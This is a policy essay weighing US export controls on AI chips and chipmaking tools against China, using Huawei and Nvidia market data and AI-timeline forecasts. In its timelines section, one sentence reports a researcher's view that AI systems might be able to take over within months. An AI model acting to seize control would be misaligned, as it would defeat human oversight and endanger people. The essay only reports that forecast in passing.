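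AI-assisted research could lengthen the lag further. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its own Claude models has risen from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent. At OpenAI, AI agents now do 5.7 working days' work per researcher each day, up from half a day. This kind of research uses chips directly to find better methods, which the companies can keep to themselves. Until now Chinese developers have made up for weak hardware by learning what others discovered. If American companies make most of their discoveries with chips that China lacks, and stop publishing them, the hardware lag will show much more clearly in the models.

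## Whether controls make the gaps close sooner

Huawei's chips, software and clusters have all improved since the American controls began, and critics argue that the controls are part of the reason. If so, the policy shortens the delay it relies on. The critics are right only if China would have progressed more slowly had its companies been free to buy whatever Nvidia sold, and its progress since 2022 doesn't establish that on its own.

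### The substitution argument

The critics' reasoning runs as follows:

1. A ban on Nvidia's chips removes a competitor that Huawei couldn't beat.
2. Chinese companies still need chips, so they buy domestic ones that they would otherwise have turned down.
3. These sales pay for research and for more factories.
4. Engineers who used to write for CUDA have to make their programs run on Chinese chips, and the faults they find help Huawei to improve CANN.
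5. Better chips and software attract more buyers, so Huawei catches up sooner than it would have done in competition with Nvidia.

ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argues that the chip controls make the gaps close sooner. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly treats DeepSeek's cheap models and Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone as "rational market responses" to the policy. Cambricon has benefited as well as Huawei, and Fortune (2025) reported in August that its revenue had risen by 4,300 per cent.

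Critics add that Nvidia loses money it could have spent on its next chips. Huawei's lag can shrink if Nvidia slows down, as well as if Huawei speeds up.

### Who sells AI chips in China

ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls shut it out. Later estimates are all far lower, but they vary. The broker Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall to about 8 per cent in 2026. The research firm IDC still ranked it first in the first half of the year, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). In September Huawei's Eric Xu told reporters that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia, based on data Huawei had collected, as 董 reported. 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) notes that Xu gave neither a figure nor a method.

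| Estimate | Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, in ABC News | Before the controls | About 95% | None given |
| Bernstein, in ABC News | 2025 | About 40% | About 40% |
| Bernstein's forecast, in ABC News | 2026 | About 8% | About 50% |
| IDC, in TechNode | First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% |

IDC counts chips shipped. Nvidia shipped 678,000 in the half-year, 44 per cent fewer than a year before, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. If Nvidia shipped nothing more in 2026 and the market stayed the same size, its share for the year would still be 17 per cent. Bernstein's forecast of 8 per cent is therefore probably too low, unless it measures something other than shipments.

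Huawei and IDC could both be right, because Huawei could lead in computing power while trailing in number of chips. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not say which products make up Nvidia's share, or whether it counted the B200 and B300. Nvidia's 678,000 chips would supply about 100,000 H100-equivalents if they were all H20s, and about 1.6 million if they were all B300s. Huawei's 572,000 chips supply roughly 340,000.

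Nvidia's sales fell by about 530,000 chips between the two half-years, while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000. Smaller Chinese companies filled some of the difference. Alibaba's chip company T-Head had 7 per cent of the market and Cambricon 5 per cent, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC follows shipped more chips than they had a year earlier. These figures fit the first two steps of the substitution argument well. According to 虎嗅网, Nvidia told investors in August that its exclusion was helping competitors gain customers and developers.

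### Beijing's part in Nvidia's decline

Washington first pushed Nvidia out of China, but since mid-2025 Beijing has helped to keep it out. By late August 2025 some Chinese customers had licences for the H20, though Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours controls, reports that Chinese official guidance and state media were warning companies not to rely on American chips. Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025) reports that Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips in September and that Huawei published its chip plans a day later. In 2026 Beijing held back the H200s that Washington had approved.

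If the Chinese government will keep Nvidia out anyway, lifting the American controls would not take away Huawei's customers. Critics can reply that Beijing was able to refuse American chips only because the controls had already given Chinese chipmakers several years without full competition. The order of events fits both accounts. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay for the Asia Society, adds a more immediate cause for the refusal. American officials had talked of keeping Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and Triolo thinks Beijing reacted by quietly telling companies not to buy the H20.

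### Do controls increase Chinese research?

The best causal evidence for the critics comes from an older rule. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft covered 77 categories of product, and the government dropped 18 of them after public comments. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used the dropped products to estimate what would have happened without the rule. They compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones:

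effect of the rule = change at affected companies − change at comparison companies

The affected companies imported almost 90 per cent less of the controlled goods from the United States and 55 per cent less from the whole world, so other countries did not make up the loss. The companies increased their research spending by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies. The effects grew over time, and private companies accounted for most of them.

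This is good evidence that controls make Chinese companies try harder. It is much weaker evidence that the companies catch up, because Liu and colleagues measured spending and patents, and a company can double its patents while foreign rivals pull further ahead. The government also considered military use and whether other countries sold the products when it chose the 18 to drop, so companies that imported them may have differed in other ways. There is less evidence on recent controls. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, say that little empirical evidence exists even on how controls affect the finances of the companies they target.

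### The study of thirty semiconductor firms

In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher tested the claim that controls slow the leaders down. He studied the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index on 30 September 2024, all from the United States or allied countries. He read their earnings calls to sort the companies into those affected by the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, those affected by the October 2022 controls, and a comparison group affected by neither. Two companies were in both affected groups. He then compared each group's research spending and patent filings in the two years before and after each set of controls, weighting every company equally.

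| Controls | Measure | Affected companies | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Research spending | About +30% | About +30% |
| 2019 | Patent filings | +21% | +12% |
| 2022 | Research spending | +68% | +27% |

Schumacher also writes in his summary that the companies affected in 2022 had more patents, but he later explains that he could not yet count their patents, which become public 18 months after filing.

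The results rule out a collapse in research, but they don't show that controls are harmless. The companies affected by the 2022 rule sold chips and machines for AI data centres, so the AI boom raised their revenue just as the controls began. Schumacher names this as a possible explanation for the results. Without the controls, the companies might have spent even more on research. The sample may also favour companies that had done well, because it was drawn from the index as it stood at the end of the period. It includes no Chinese companies, so the study cannot show whether Chinese rivals sped up.

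Nvidia's later results support this. Its data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, although licensed H200 sales made up less than 1 per cent of it. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a much harsher case, in which American chip companies lose all their business in China, and estimates the loss at about $77 billion in the first year. Losing China would hurt Nvidia's research budget more if demand elsewhere stopped growing.

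### Plans that predate the controls

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. Its 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. Gregory Allen shows in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that a 2015 roadmap set targets for Chinese-made DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. People close to the Chinese EUV project now expect it to produce working chips around 2030. It therefore isn't clear that the controls have sped up China's EUV machine, although official targets are a poor guide to what China would have achieved under open trade.

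Controls may have added money and urgency to China's existing effort to build its own chip industry. According to ITIF, China's national chip funds grew from 139 billion yuan in 2014 to 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Allen accepts that controls increased the desire for Chinese suppliers. In April 2018 Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American chips, and the following year the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time on removing American technology. YMTC faced no significant controls at the time but acted because it feared future ones, and that fear would probably remain if Washington lifted the present controls.

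Allen's second argument is that desire isn't enough to close a gap. China came to dominate solar cells and became very strong in electric cars without any American controls. In chips, its progress has depended more on how difficult each technology is than on how tightly Washington restricted it. This comparison is suggestive but rough, because Washington chose to restrict the technologies that were hardest to copy.

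### Buyers were not what Huawei lacked

Guaranteed customers help a company progress faster when it has unsold chips or idle factories, but Huawei has neither. When Xu was asked how Huawei would persuade AI developers to train on Ascend, he said the question was how many chips it could supply. He expects supply to meet demand in about 2029 worldwide, and perhaps later in China. 虎嗅网 reports that Huawei's Yu Chengdong has admitted that China's advanced factories can't make enough chips for both phones and AI. The shortages of memory and good lithography machines would limit output however many customers Huawei had.

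Scarcity does raise prices. The quoted price of the Ascend 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000. Huawei is making an estimated 750,000 of them this year, so an extra 20,000 yuan each would bring in 15 billion yuan, equal to about 4 per cent of the 2024 state fund. Higher memory prices take up part of that gain.

The protected market is also small compared with Nvidia's. Morgan Stanley estimates that Chinese suppliers will sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in that much in about three weeks. Exports add little to the Chinese suppliers' sales because Chinese cloud companies have built hardly any AI data centres abroad, as AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* explains. Huawei also has too few chips even for China.

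Huawei's share of the Chinese market can rise even as it falls further behind Nvidia. If Nvidia leaves, Huawei's share grows even if Huawei makes no more chips and no better ones. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported that Chinese chips had passed half the Chinese market by July. Meanwhile, Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that its new Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell.

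The critics have a stronger case on software. Few Chinese developers had a reason to learn CANN when they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, and a shortage of machines doesn't stop them from improving it now. But the controls aren't the only cause of the narrowing gap. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip business, says frontier developers everywhere are moving to new programming languages that make CUDA less important, though Liao has an interest in describing Nvidia's advantage as fading. Such a shift would have helped Huawei even without the controls.

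### Chip controls and equipment controls

A ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, and a ban on chipmaking machines sends customers to Chinese toolmakers. But the machine ban also deprives Huawei's factories of equipment they need, so the substitution argument is a stronger objection to chip controls than to machine controls. ITIF supports restricting machines because "it’s much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish", even though it wants fewer controls on chips.

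Controls on memory work like controls on machines in this respect. The ban on HBM leaves Huawei with fewer chips, but it also gives CXMT customers who would reject its stacks if they could still buy from Samsung.

Triolo argues that equipment controls backfire too, only more slowly, because Chinese factories that can't buy foreign tools give Chinese toolmakers a place to test and improve their own. The figures up to 2024 give this limited support. Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6 per cent of the equipment that factories in China bought in 2023 by CSIS's count, and 15 per cent by Bernstein's. Research spending at the eight largest listed toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly from 2021. Allen suggests that growth slowed because the 2022 rules cut these companies off from American parts and experts, and because their customers were busy stockpiling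 foreign machines.

The stockpiling also shows that the equipment controls had not removed foreign competition for Chinese toolmakers. The three largest American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, because the rules still allowed older types of machine. A much stricter ban would deny Chinese factories more equipment, but it would also send more business to Chinese toolmakers.

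Banning chip sales to China while freely selling it chipmaking machines would help Huawei most. Huawei would have captive customers and, as the lapsed Dutch licence of 2019 suggests, much better factories. Selling chips while withholding the machines would hold Huawei back most, but China would get the computing power immediately.

### Three policies and what each needs to last

Triolo compares a complete ban, the existing thresholds, and a sliding scale that would permit better chips as the frontier advances. Huang and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, have argued for selling China less advanced chips to keep its developers dependent, an argument that, taken to its conclusion, would support selling freely.

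| Policy | What has to last | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny all advanced chips and machines | China's inability to make good substitutes in quantity | Chinese EUV machines and plentiful Chinese HBM |
| Sell chips a fixed distance behind the frontier | A Huawei lag longer than that distance | Huawei matching the chips on offer |
| Sell freely to keep buyers dependent | Developers' reliance on CUDA, and Beijing's tolerance of it | A Chinese ban, or a complete move to CANN |

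Suppose Washington always allowed the sale of chips two years behind Nvidia's best. At the long-run doubling time of 1.43 years, these chips would be about 2.6 times slower than the best. If Huawei were four years behind, they would also be about 2.6 times faster than Huawei's, so Chinese companies would want them. Once Huawei was only two years behind, the allowed chips would be no faster than Huawei's, and Chinese companies would want them only to get more chips.

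The January 2026 rule on the H200 set a fixed ceiling instead, so it will stop being useful sooner. Huawei's 960DT should have a TPP of about 16,000, nearly the same as the H200's. In its 2025 roadmap, Huawei planned to release the chip in late 2027, but in September 2026 it moved the launch up to the first quarter of 2027. Triolo would count only Nvidia's Rubin or Feynman generation as advanced, which would allow Blackwell sales.

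Recent events give the least support to selling chips freely. Beijing turned down chips that its own companies wanted, even though domestic supply was still short. FDD expects China to treat any access as temporary, buying chips while it builds replacements. A complete ban avoids that problem, but it must produce the longest delay to be worthwhile, because it gives up both the revenue and any chance of keeping developers on CUDA.

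### Evidence that would decide between them

The most useful thing to learn is whether an Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Huawei chip or is used in addition to one. If it replaces one, sales weaken Huawei, which is a case for allowing them. If Huawei sells every chip it can make regardless, each Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power. Rising prices and unfilled orders suggest that Nvidia sales in 2026 would mostly add to that power rather than replace Huawei chips.

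If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, it would test whether selling China older Nvidia chips slows the adoption of Huawei's Ascend chips and CANN software. If Ascend prices held and Huawei still sold out, that would support denying China the chips. If Ascend orders fell and developers stopped maintaining the CANN versions of their software, the case for selling older chips would be much stronger. If developers took the H200s but kept improving CANN, keeping China dependent on American chips would look like a poor basis for policy.

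Huawei's lag behind Nvidia is a better test of the critics' claim than its market share. If the lag fell well below three years while SMIC still had no EUV machines, the critics would have a strong case that captive customers and forced practice had helped Huawei more than the missing tools had hurt it. They would not have a strong case if the lag stayed near four years, even if Huawei took most of the Chinese market.

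Researchers could apply the method of Liu and colleagues to chipmaking equipment by comparing tools that Washington restricts with similar ones that it doesn't. For example, some etching tools for stacked chips need a licence, while most bonding machines do not. If Chinese toolmakers close the gap faster in etching than in bonding, after allowing for how hard each tool is to make, the equipment controls are reducing the time they remain effective.

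## What the time gained is worth

Huawei will probably stay about three to four years behind Nvidia for the rest of the decade. That delay justifies the controls only if, during that time, AI gains a capability that Washington wants to have first or keep from China.

### The closing date and the arrival date

The closing date is when China can supply enough of its own computing power for a given use. The arrival date is when AI becomes good enough for that use to matter. In the table, "early" means within two or three years and "late" means in ten years or more.

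| Gap closes | AI arrives | What the controls achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Early | The most. China lacks chips when they matter most. |
| Early | Late | The least. China has its own chip industry by then, and American companies have lost a market. |
| Early | Early | Anything from a decisive few months to nothing, depending on which comes first. |
| Late | Late | Possibly a lot, but Washington has to enforce the controls and keep its allies' support for a decade or more. |

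Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who supports the controls, suggested that "super powerful AI" could emerge by 2026 or 2027, according to ICLE. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects the restrictions to help China win in the long term, "unless AI does something in the short-term".

Forecast arrival dates have since moved closer. In early 2025 the researcher Nathan Lambert guessed 2030 or a little later. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months. Many others remain sceptical.

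The closing date depends on what the chips are for. China already has enough chips for one very good model, but its total chip output will probably stay far below America's beyond 2030. For uses that need huge numbers of chips, a late closing date and an early arrival date now look like the most probable combination, which is the best case for the controls.

Even then, only the part of the gap that the controls cause counts as time gained. The rough calculation that converted America's sevenfold lead in computing power into a lag of 11 months implies that each halving of China's computing power adds about four months. If the controls have halved it, they have gained about four months rather than 11.

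### When AI does the research

A few months could matter a great deal if AI is speeding up AI research. The best public evidence of such a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it.

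The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

Doubling the overall pace requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better methods are only one source of progress, so they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, then:

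rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Doubling or tripling discoveries with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas run out first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold.

The same formula suggests that chips matter more once AI does the research. If Chinese developers had a seventh of America's computing power but as many researchers of equal skill, they would make discoveries at √(1/7), or 38 per cent, of the American rate. If AI agents replaced the researchers in both countries, labour would also depend on chips, and the rate would fall to a seventh, or 14 per cent. This calculation leaves out what Chinese developers learn from others, which has so far been a great deal.

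Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates forward, mainly because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they fit it to METR's estimate.

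This forecast deserves some caution, because less than three months earlier even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the acceleration that the group now infers from METR's work. A model that underestimated the pace of progress so badly could also overestimate it. But even if the forecast slips by two or three years, the superhuman researcher would probably still arrive before Chinese factories are mass-producing chips with their own EUV machines.

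A six-month lead is worth more when progress is faster. If AI has doubled the pace, the lead amounts to a year of progress at the old rate, and if AI has made progress ten times as fast, it amounts to five years.

A lead of a few months is decisive only if the leader uses it to do something the follower can't later undo, such as disabling the follower's weapons or making its own invulnerable. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says strategic planners believe that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will "usher in the hundred-year dynasty". It does not explain how such a short lead would produce lasting dominance.

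### If capabilities spread within months

The opposing view is that a lead in models is short and cannot be made to last. Chatham House argues that developers will get round any single point of control. Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by well under a year, and in cyber security by about four months. China could close the gap overnight by theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

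If so, the lead gives time to prepare. Anthropic used the lead this way when it released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Four months may be long enough for a browser maker to fix the flaws that a new model finds, but it is too short for a power company to replace equipment that it expected to use for 20 years.

Developers could also use the lead to work on safety. A company six months ahead of its Chinese rivals can delay a release by up to six months without falling behind them. However, each leading American company's closest rival is another American company. Export controls don't slow competition between American companies, and that competition may use up the time the controls gain.

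### One model or millions of copies

CSIS argues that a country's total number of chips matters less than whether China can gather enough for one leading developer. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. Yet the largest training cluster at the time had about 100,000 chips, which China could match. CSIS expects matching the largest clusters to become much harder by 2030, when a single frontier model might need millions of chips and a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestic ones would no longer be enough.

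CSIS thus expects the controls to constrain China more over time, the opposite of Dylan Patel's view. The disagreement is about whether Chinese chip production or the needs of frontier training will grow faster. In Epoch AI's high-growth case, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, enough for several training runs of a million chips each. CSIS's prediction depends on Chinese memory makers doing worse than in that case.

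Running a model for a whole economy or army depends on a country's total supply of computing power. Dylan Patel says that, to some extent, training a model "does effectively nothing" until someone uses it at scale. If China stole the best American model tomorrow, it could run about a seventh as many copies as the United States, and fewer if its chips were less efficient. Theft, distillation and published research don't remove this American advantage, so it is a more durable reason for the controls than any lead in model quality.

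Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, draws the opposite conclusion in an opinion column for The Washington Times (2026), calling chip denial more of a speed bump than a roadblock. He writes that factories, government offices and military units can run trained models on weaker chips if they have plenty of them. But Huawei does not expect its supply to meet demand until about 2029, so China does not have plenty of chips.

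The argument is stronger for small models. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, describes how open models let Chinese companies use AI cheaply in factories, logistics and robotics. Data from that use could then improve the next models. A factory robot does not need a frontier model, and the controls do little to keep China from building millions of such robots.

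### What the Chinese military buys

Many military systems need little computing power. A drone that recognises vehicles has to do so on a small, battery-powered processor far below any export threshold. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military* lists the uses the Pentagon saw China investing in during 2024: unmanned systems, intelligence analysis, help with decisions, cyber operations and information campaigns. Analysing a continent's worth of satellite images or running thousands of hacking agents would take a large data centre, but most of the other work could be done with much less computing power.

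Some of the purchases in Chinese procurement records are small. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, has been on the American trade blacklist since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Its cyber security school had signed two seven-month contracts that January to rent servers with eight H200s each, for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Another institute bought computing services that required at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations.

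Each of the January contracts cost about 441,000 yuan. If each covered one server around the clock, the university paid about $1.60 per chip-hour, which does not suggest severe scarcity. The eight H200s in one server have about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, and a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, takes up 800 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The university could therefore run one of China's best models on a single rented server. Controls that limit the national supply will rarely affect a buyer this small.

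There is also evidence that the restrictions hurt. The Pentagon's 2025 report found that the Chinese military still relied on American AI chips, according to FDD (2025). A year later, the US-China commission reported that the military was still trying to get Nvidia's best chips and that Huawei's and Cambricon's trailed them, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Buyers who risk exposure for a foreign chip presumably find the Chinese alternatives worse, or don't want to rewrite their software. Much less is publicly known about how many Chinese chips the military uses. If it gets priority for Huawei's output, a national shortage will mainly affect commercial developers.

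### What the controls cost

Lost sales are the easiest cost to measure and have so far been easy to bear. Nvidia's revenue has more than doubled in a year with almost no sales to China. ICLE cites a SemiAnalysis finding that other customers made up for the toolmakers' lost Chinese business within a few quarters. Losing Chinese sales would hurt much more if the AI boom ended.

Chinese retaliation has already changed American policy. USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) accuses Beijing of using its hold over supply chains as a weapon. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced the controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and motors. In a truce, China then suspended most of these controls,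 and Washington suspended a rule that extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. China can therefore make some American controls too harmful to the United States to keep.

Enforcement gets harder as purchases get smaller. Reuters could not find contact details for the company that sold the university its two H200s. To stop sales like that, the US government would probably have to track individual chips worldwide, which would somewhat burden every legitimate buyer.

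Allies bear part of the cost of the controls but have little say in them. ASML made 29 per cent of its 2023 sales in China, and the Dutch government at first disagreed with Washington about where to set the threshold for chipmaking. Chatham House thinks frequent policy changes do further damage, because governments and companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan cannot plan around rules that one president tightens and the next relaxes. It links the growing interest in national AI systems partly to this unpredictability.

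ICLE raises the risk of a war over Taiwan, which would outweigh all the other drawbacks. If Chinese companies cannot buy TSMC's best chips, China loses less by attacking Taiwan, while the United States would lose as much as before. ICLE doesn't estimate how much this raises the chance of war. The effect may be small, because Chinese industry still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan and Beijing's claim to the island is older than the chip industry. But even a small increase in the chance of war would be a lot to accept for a few months' lead in AI.

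Export controls could help or hinder AI safety agreements. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause and governments then to reach an international agreement, which would mean little without China. If China believes the US is trying to hold it back, it has good reason to suspect any limit that would keep it in its current position. But China asked for relief from the memory controls in the 2025 trade talks, so the US could offer that in return for an agreement.

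Verification may suffer most. CSIS expects China to conceal large clusters, perhaps inside industrial sites that already use a lot of electricity. It thinks Washington might learn of a major advance one or two years late. Chips made and sold inside China also leave no foreign sales records for inspectors to compare with what they find.

### Which mistakes Washington could correct

Supporters' best argument is that wrongly selling chips would be a worse mistake than wrongly withholding them, so they don't have to be sure that AI will arrive early. If Washington withholds chips and AI develops slowly, it can allow sales again, as it did with the H200, and the loss is mostly money. If it allows the sale of millions of chips and AI can do the work of top experts by 2028, it cannot get the chips back. Even a modest chance of the second outcome would justify several years of lost sales.

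The critics' best reply is that the United States can't simply resume sales. When it offered the H200, the Chinese government kept the chips out. Chinese developers have meanwhile moved their software to Ascend, and they will still know how to use it if the controls end. On this view, the United States has permanently given up its hold on the Chinese market for a temporary chip shortage, which doesn't stop a missile laboratory from renting a server or Chinese developers from building a leading model.

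A batch of AI chips sold to China loses most of its importance within three years because the world's stock grows so fast, but withholding chips could help create a Chinese software industry that competes with Nvidia for decades. The case for chip controls is therefore stronger if AI arrives before about 2030, and the case against them is stronger if it arrives much later. Chipmaking machines stay useful for much longer than chips, so withholding the machines makes sense even for someone who has no idea when AI will arrive.
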